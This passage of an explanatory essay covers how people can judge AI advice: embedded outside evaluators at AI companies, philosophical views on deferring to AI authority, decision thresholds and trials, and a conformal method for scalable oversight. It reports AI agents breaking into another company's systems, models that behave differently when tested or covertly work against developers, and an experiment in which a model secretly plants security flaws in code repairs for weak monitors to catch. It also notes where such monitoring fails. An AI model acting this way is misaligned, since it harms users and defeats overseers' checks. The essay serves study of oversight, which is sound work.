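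Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one. Their qualifications were the same under both, so a plant's neighbour would have learned more by asking who had paid for the audit than by checking the auditor's qualifications.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got them all together. The repeat measurements may have been essential, and they were possible because a second team could go to the same chimney with its own instruments.

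### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders examine their systems from within. Pressure for this grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

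The arrangements differ a good deal. The table draws on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
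| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions. It can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
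| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Evaluators had to negotiate for these rights. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express, people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

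Apollo can't publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such work and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

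As in Gujarat's old system, the company chooses its evaluator in all these arrangements. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff. Funding varies more. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donations and public money. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

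Anthropic's other large partnership, with Accenture, is closer to the old Gujarat model because Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluation work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

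An unpaid evaluator still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, which decides whether to invite it back. The right to complain in public partly offsets this incentive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so. A lay reader can't assess those conclusions, but she can look for such a statement and treat its absence from a later report as a warning.

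The regress of vouching has also taken a new form. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which in their own words had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Anyone relying on their report is relying partly on those agents. (The magazine has an interest of its own, which it discloses: its parent company has sued OpenAI.)

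The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards they should check against are settled. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, it will be following the two practices that the Gujarat experiment removed.

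### What an audit means for one piece of advice

If the patient's adviser were a model from one of these companies, she could not learn from METR's publications whether the tablets are better than the infusion. The publications cover whole models, companies' risk reports and the systems that monitor AI agents.

Outside audits can make some explanations of bad advice less likely. If Apollo found no sign that OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers, a reviewer using one of those models would have less reason to fear that it was misleading her on purpose. Transluce's work bears less directly on the advice she receives, since it will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception. The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models matters little to her, because she uses a released one. METR's access at Anthropic would mainly help her judge whether the company is concealing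 a known danger. She learns almost nothing from a company meeting the White House deadline until she knows what its auditor examined and found.

The effect on her decision is probably small. If the model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases like hers, and one in a hundred of those errors is deliberate, an audit that ruled out deliberate errors would reduce the error rate from 10 to 9.9 per cent. The same audit could matter far more to a company that lets thousands of AI agents work unsupervised, because a single deliberate act there might do more harm than all the ordinary mistakes.

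To help the patient, an auditor would have to check the kind of advice she is getting. It could draw 300 of the model's answers to cancer patients at random and have oncologists grade them without knowing which model wrote them. She would then have a record of how the model did on cases like hers, judged by people the developer had neither chosen nor paid. The assessments announced so far concentrate on dangerous behaviour instead.

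## Deciding on advice that stays unverified

Suppose an AI system recommends that the patient take the tablets rather than the infusion, and it has been right about 95 per cent of such choices. She has checked what she can, confirming the facts about her own life and looking up some of the citations, but she still can't tell whether the tablets suit her tumour. The recommendation also bothers her because her aunt did badly on a similar drug. She can't wait for certainty, since the tumour may grow in the meantime.

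### Replacing her own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about what a reviewer should do with her own reasons once an authority has given a verdict. According to *preemption*, the verdict replaces them. Joseph Raz developed the idea for authorities that tell people what to do, such as arbitrators. Arbitration would be pointless if both sides heard the ruling and then acted on their own view of who was right. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. She argues that someone who learns what an authority believes should believe it for that reason, and not rely on any others for or against it.

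The main argument for preemption is about accuracy. If the adviser is right more often than the patient, she will do best by always adopting its answer. Whenever her own reasons lead her to choose a different answer, she replaces a more reliable answer with a less reliable one.

On the *total evidence view*, the adviser's answer is one reason among others, though possibly a very strong one. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, Jäger (2015) objects that preemption gives especially bad results when the person and the authority already agree. A patient who had a good reason to prefer the tablets before she asked would have to stop relying on that reason once her adviser recommended them. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Lackey (2016) argues that neither always adding the adviser's answer to one's own reasons nor always replacing them with it is right as a general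 policy.

A calculation shows where the two views differ. If an adviser is right 95 per cent of the time, the odds are 19 to 1 that its answer is correct. Suppose the patient's own opinions are right 70 per cent of the time, and her errors are independent of the adviser's.

| Her own opinion | Chance the tablets are better, under preemption | Under the total evidence view |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the tablets | 95% | 98% |
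| Favours the infusion | 95% | 89% |

The tablets are the more likely answer in every cell, and her opinion could reverse that only if it were right more than 95 per cent of the time. So if she only has to pick the more likely answer, both views lead to the same choice. They lead to different levels of confidence, which matters when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

The table also assumes that the advice doesn't already account for her reasons. The adviser may have learned from thousands of cases like her aunt's bad experience, so counting it again would probably be a mistake. But if she restarted a blood thinner in June and the adviser has only her records from March, she has information the adviser lacks.

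Lange defends a total evidence view for AI systems that have proved reliable. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the area where people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

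Lange thinks preemption is riskier with AI systems than with people because users may assume that a system with such good results has already taken their reasons into account. If the system returns only an answer, they give up their own reasons without receiving any others.

In practice Lange's rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests, because the user defers outside those four situations. It adds a way to sort doubts. The patient's worry about her aunt doesn't clearly fit any of the four, but taking a blood thinner fits the last one, and she can deal with that by telling the system and asking again. A disagreement between two advisers is harder, because the rule requires her to reconsider but gives her no way to decide whom to believe.

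### Can an AI system be an authority?

Some philosophers would reject the question of how to defer to an AI authority because they think there is no such thing. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. A person who successfully makes such a system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid with it, and the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. IBME's *New Publication*, a short summary of that article, says that AI alone can hold only weak authority in certain contexts. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, gives a different reason, that language models can't take responsibility or be held accountable for what they say.

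Rico Hauswald proposed in 2025 to change the concept of authority instead, so that it covers AI systems as well as people. Bell (2026) writes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that Hauswald starts from cases in which people already defer to things that have no beliefs or give no testimony. Bell thinks this change does little to settle questions such as when to rely on an AI system. Bell suggests treating the system as if it were a human witness for a particular question, which requires knowing where the comparison holds.

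Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, disputes the argument that laypeople owe experts and AI systems the same blind trust because they can't see inside either. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy between experts and AI was meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They regard AI as a new kind of case that may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

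The patient doesn't have to settle most of this dispute. It is reasonable to act on a thermometer's reading if the thermometer has proved accurate, even though it doesn't understand fever, and the accuracy argument for deferring to an adviser likewise requires only that the adviser be accurate. The dispute matters more for responsibility. If the oncologist gives reckless advice, the patient can complain to a regulator who can take away the oncologist's licence, and Mizrahi is right that nothing comparable can happen to a language model. The hybrid that Ferrario and colleagues propose also seems a better description of an oncologist using an AI system than of a patient using one, because the patient brings so little expertise to the partnership.

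### When doubts should change the decision

The patient may feel that this particular answer is wrong, whatever the adviser is. Suppose she doubts 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones, like the careful reviewer whose adviser was right in 90 cases out of 100. Her own adviser is better, and is wrong in only 50 cases out of 1,000.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
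|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has doubts | 95 | 30 |
| She has no doubts | 855 | 20 |

Her doubts are quite a good signal, since wrong advice is six times as likely to cause them as right advice. But when she has doubts, the advice is still right in 95 of 125 cases, or 76 per cent. If she chose the other treatment whenever she doubted the recommended one, whether tablets or infusion, she would correct 30 mistakes and make 95 new ones. Her accuracy would fall from 95 to 88.5 per cent.

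Overriding the recommendation would be even worse if there were more than two treatments, because she could be right to reject it and still not know which of the others is right.

Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so overriding whenever in doubt improves accuracy only if wrong advice is more than 19 times as likely as right advice to raise doubts. If the adviser were wrong 20 per cent of the time and the reviewer doubted at the same rates, then in 1,000 cases she would doubt 120 wrong recommendations and 80 right ones, and overriding would raise her accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent. With doubts this reliable, overriding helps only when the adviser is wrong more than one time in seven. A reviewer who learned to act on her doubts with a mediocre adviser should therefore trust them less when a better one replaces it.

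The strongest argument for overriding is that some doubts are much more informative than others. Suppose that in 25 of the 125 doubtful cases, the reviewer notices that the adviser has got an important fact about her wrong, and that the advice is wrong in 20 of those 25. If she overrides only those 25, she corrects 20 mistakes and introduces five, which raises her accuracy to 96.5 per cent. Her other 100 doubts are vaguer, and the advice is right in 90 of those cases.

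To use these figures, a reviewer would need to know how often her doubts had been justified, so she would have to record them and what happened afterwards. The 60 per cent figure is also generous, since people in experiments often followed wrong AI answers they could have checked.

### What another check is worth

A doubt too weak to justify overriding the adviser can still justify another check. Suppose a specialist clinic can establish for certain which treatment is better. If the reviewer sent it all 125 doubtful cases, the clinic would find 30 mistakes, about one for every four checks. In the 875 cases without doubts, it would find only one mistake for every 44 checks.

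When she has doubts, the check is therefore worth buying if it costs less than 24 per cent of the harm a mistake would do. When she has none, the limit is 2.3 per cent. If the wrong treatment would do $20,000 worth of harm, she should pay up to $4,800 for a check when she has doubts and about $460 when she has none. At prices in between, she should check only the doubtful cases, and she will be right 98 per cent of the time.

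Real checks are also fallible. Suppose she can get a second opinion that is right 90 per cent of the time, including in the doubtful cases, and whose errors are independent of the adviser's. If it disagrees with advice she already doubts, the chance that the advice is wrong rises from 24 to 74 per cent, so she should switch. If it agrees, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. Getting this opinion in every doubtful case raises her accuracy in those cases from 76 to 90 per cent, so each opinion is worth up to 14 per cent of the harm from a mistake.

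In a case without doubts, the advice is right 97.7 per cent of the time, so neither a lost debate nor a contrary second opinion should change which answer she chooses. Even in a doubtful case, a second opinion shouldn't change her choice if it is right less than 76 per cent of the time.

### How sure she needs to be

These calculations treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Often they aren't. Let *G* be what the patient gains by taking the tablets instead of the infusion if the advice is right, and *L* what she loses by taking them if it is wrong. If the chance that it is right is *p*, her average gain from following it is

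*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is positive when

*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If the worst outcome is a few weeks of nausea, the loss might be half the gain, and she should follow the advice if it has more than a one in three chance of being right. If the tablets could kill her, the loss might be 30 times the gain, and the advice would need about a 97 per cent chance of being right.

| Loss compared with gain | Chance of being right that she needs | With doubts (76%) | Without doubts (97.7%) |
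|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | Follow | Follow |
| 10 times | 91% | Decline | Follow |
| 30 times | 97% | Decline | Follow |
| 100 times | 99% | Decline | Decline |

The choice between preemption and total evidence can now affect what she does. If the loss is ten times the gain, she should take the tablets under preemption, which gives a 95 per cent chance that they are better. If her own opinion favours the infusion, the total evidence view puts that chance at 89 per cent, which is just too low to justify taking them.

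Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) make a related argument in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, that using AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high. To apply the threshold, the patient needs only a good estimate of the chance that the advice is right, but that estimate is hardest to get when the stakes are high. If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, the advice needs a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, and even a record of 3,000 cases without a mistake barely supports that figure.

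High stakes also change what a check is for. When the possible loss is small, she would follow doubtful advice even without a check, so checking protects her from bad advice. When the loss is 30 times the gain, she would decline unchecked advice, so checking lets her accept it if it is good. The advice has a 76 per cent chance of being good, so a perfect check is worth up to 76 per cent of the gain from the right treatment.

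The gain and loss depend on the alternative. If there were no infusion and refusing the tablets left the tumour untreated, the gain from good advice would be far larger, and she could accept a much lower chance that the advice was right. Reviewers can easily miss this when refusing looks like the cautious option.

### Trying the advice out

Sometimes the reviewer can test advice by following it on a small scale. If a system recommends a tablet for some illness, she can see whether patients who take it get better without understanding why it should work. This makes trials one of the few checks that don't become harder as the adviser's reasoning gets further beyond her.

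The simplest version is a pilot, in which a hospital could give the tablets to 20 patients before changing its policy for everyone. That would reveal a common problem, such as patients being unable to keep the tablets down. But if the tablets cause a fatal reaction in one patient in 100, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the 20 will have one.

A pilot also can't show how the same patients would have done on the infusion. A *randomised comparison* deals with this by using chance to decide who gets which treatment, so the two groups tend to be alike in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Suppose 70 per cent of the patients on tablets go into remission, and 60 per cent of those on the infusion. With 400 patients in each group, the true difference is probably between about 3 and 17 points, so the tablets look better. With 50 in each group, the uncertainty is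 about 19 points either way, and the infusion could easily be the better treatment.

The hospital can test the AI system in the same way. It could follow the system's recommendations for a random half of its patients and its doctors' usual choices for the rest, then compare how the two groups do, without working out which individual recommendations were right. A single patient can sometimes run a trial on herself, for example by switching at random between two headache pills for several weeks, but this doesn't work for a treatment that is supposed to cure her.

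She can still take a *reversible step*, which limits how much she loses if the advice is wrong. Suppose she would lose 30 times the possible gain by following bad advice to the end, but could tell within a month that it was bad and stop after losing only twice the gain. The chance of being right that the advice needs before she acts on it falls from 97 to 67 per cent. Advice with a 76 per cent chance is therefore worth trying for a month, though it was too risky to accept outright.

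This depends heavily on the harm appearing within the month. A drug that damages the heart after five years would pass any one-month trial. If only half of bad recommendations can be recognised within the month, and she continues with the rest, the average loss from bad advice is 16 times the gain from good advice. She would then need a 94 per cent chance that the advice is good, so the trial is no longer worthwhile.

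Pilots can also mislead because they differ from ordinary use. Hospitals may choose healthier patients for a pilot and watch them more closely. An AI adviser that can detect that it is being tested may behave differently afterwards. A large randomised comparison has the same weakness if it leaves out people like the patient, for example because they take blood thinners.

Some decisions don't allow a small first step. A surgeon can't remove part of a kidney to see how the patient would do without the whole one, and nobody can recall genetically modified mosquitoes once they have bred in the wild. The patient can at least look for trials of the surgery on other people, but there may be no earlier cases to learn from before the first release of the mosquitoes. If the advice is good, waiting for a trial also leaves everyone who gets the old treatment in the meantime worse off.

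### Adjusting caution as results come in

An organisation that makes many decisions can use the results of earlier ones to decide how cautious to be with the next. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a method for doing this. It draws on conformal decision theory, a branch of statistics for adjusting decisions as results arrive. Methods of this kind guarantee a limit on the rate of harm without any assumptions about how the cases arise.

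The method needs an AI system that proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One option must always be a safe default, such as doing nothing. Overseers, which can be weaker AI models, also score every option. Someone has to choose a target rate of harm, α, and find out after each decision whether it caused harm.

For each option, the method adds up how far the overseers' scores differ from the scores they gave the default. This total is the penalty. The method then picks the option with the highest value of

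usefulness − λ × penalty

Here λ is the level of caution. At zero, the system ignores the overseers, and at a high enough level it always chooses the default. After each decision, the method updates the level:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Harm is 1 if the decision did harm and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. With a target of 5 per cent and an η of 0.3, each harmful decision raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless decisions to offset one harmful one.

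Overman and Bayati prove that after *T* decisions, the average harm is at most

α + ((λ\* − λ₀) ÷ η + 1) ÷ *T*

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ\* is the level above which the system always chooses the default. The proof uses the fact that the default does no harm. Once λ passes λ\*, it can only fall, so it never gets more than one adjustment above that level. Since every harmful decision pushes λ up, the number of harmful decisions can exceed the target only by a fixed amount.

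For example, if λ starts at 0 and λ\* is 3, that amount is 11. With a 5 per cent target, 300 decisions could then include up to 26 harmful ones (8.7 per cent) instead of 15, and 3,000 decisions could include up to 161 (5.4 per cent). The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the cases.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three repairs for each of 300 real software problems. The most thorough repair had a 50% chance of coming from a model secretly instructed to add a security flaw. The quickest repair served as the safe default. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored the repairs after seeing four randomly chosen files from the project.

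The last column of the table adds a comparison that isn't in the paper. It shows roughly how many problems someone would solve by ignoring the overseers and choosing at random between the thorough repair and the default, with the odds set to give the same rate of flaws.

| Policy | Repairs with a planted flaw | Problems solved | Solved by choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
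| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough repair | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, as the theorem predicts. But at best it solved only about one percentage point more problems than random choice, or three or four out of 300, so the overseers seem to have added little. Most of the control came from learning after each decision whether the chosen repair contained a flaw. The method also stayed close to its targets with a single overseer.

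The overseers' quality still matters in theory. If they give a harmful option almost the same score as the default, λ has to become very large before the method rejects that option, and more harm can occur in the meantime. If they can't tell the two apart at all, the penalty is zero and the guarantee fails.

Overman and Bayati also tested the method on text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. In one game, targets of 5, 10 and 15 per cent produced violation rates of 6.2, 10.9 and 12.7 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent without oversight. At the 15 per cent target, the system scored about as well as it did without oversight.

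The researchers knew which repairs contained a planted flaw, but a reviewer often won't find out whether advice was flawed, even after acting on it. The theorem still holds when feedback is late, if the delay is limited, and when feedback contains random errors, if they cancel out on average. Harm that nobody ever notices meets neither condition, and it would make the system less cautious because the method would count it as success. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

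A hospital would also have trouble with the safe default, since the standard cancer treatment harms some patients. In the games, the researchers counted only violations beyond those of the least harmful option available. A hospital can't do that for an individual patient, because it never sees how she would have done on the other treatment.
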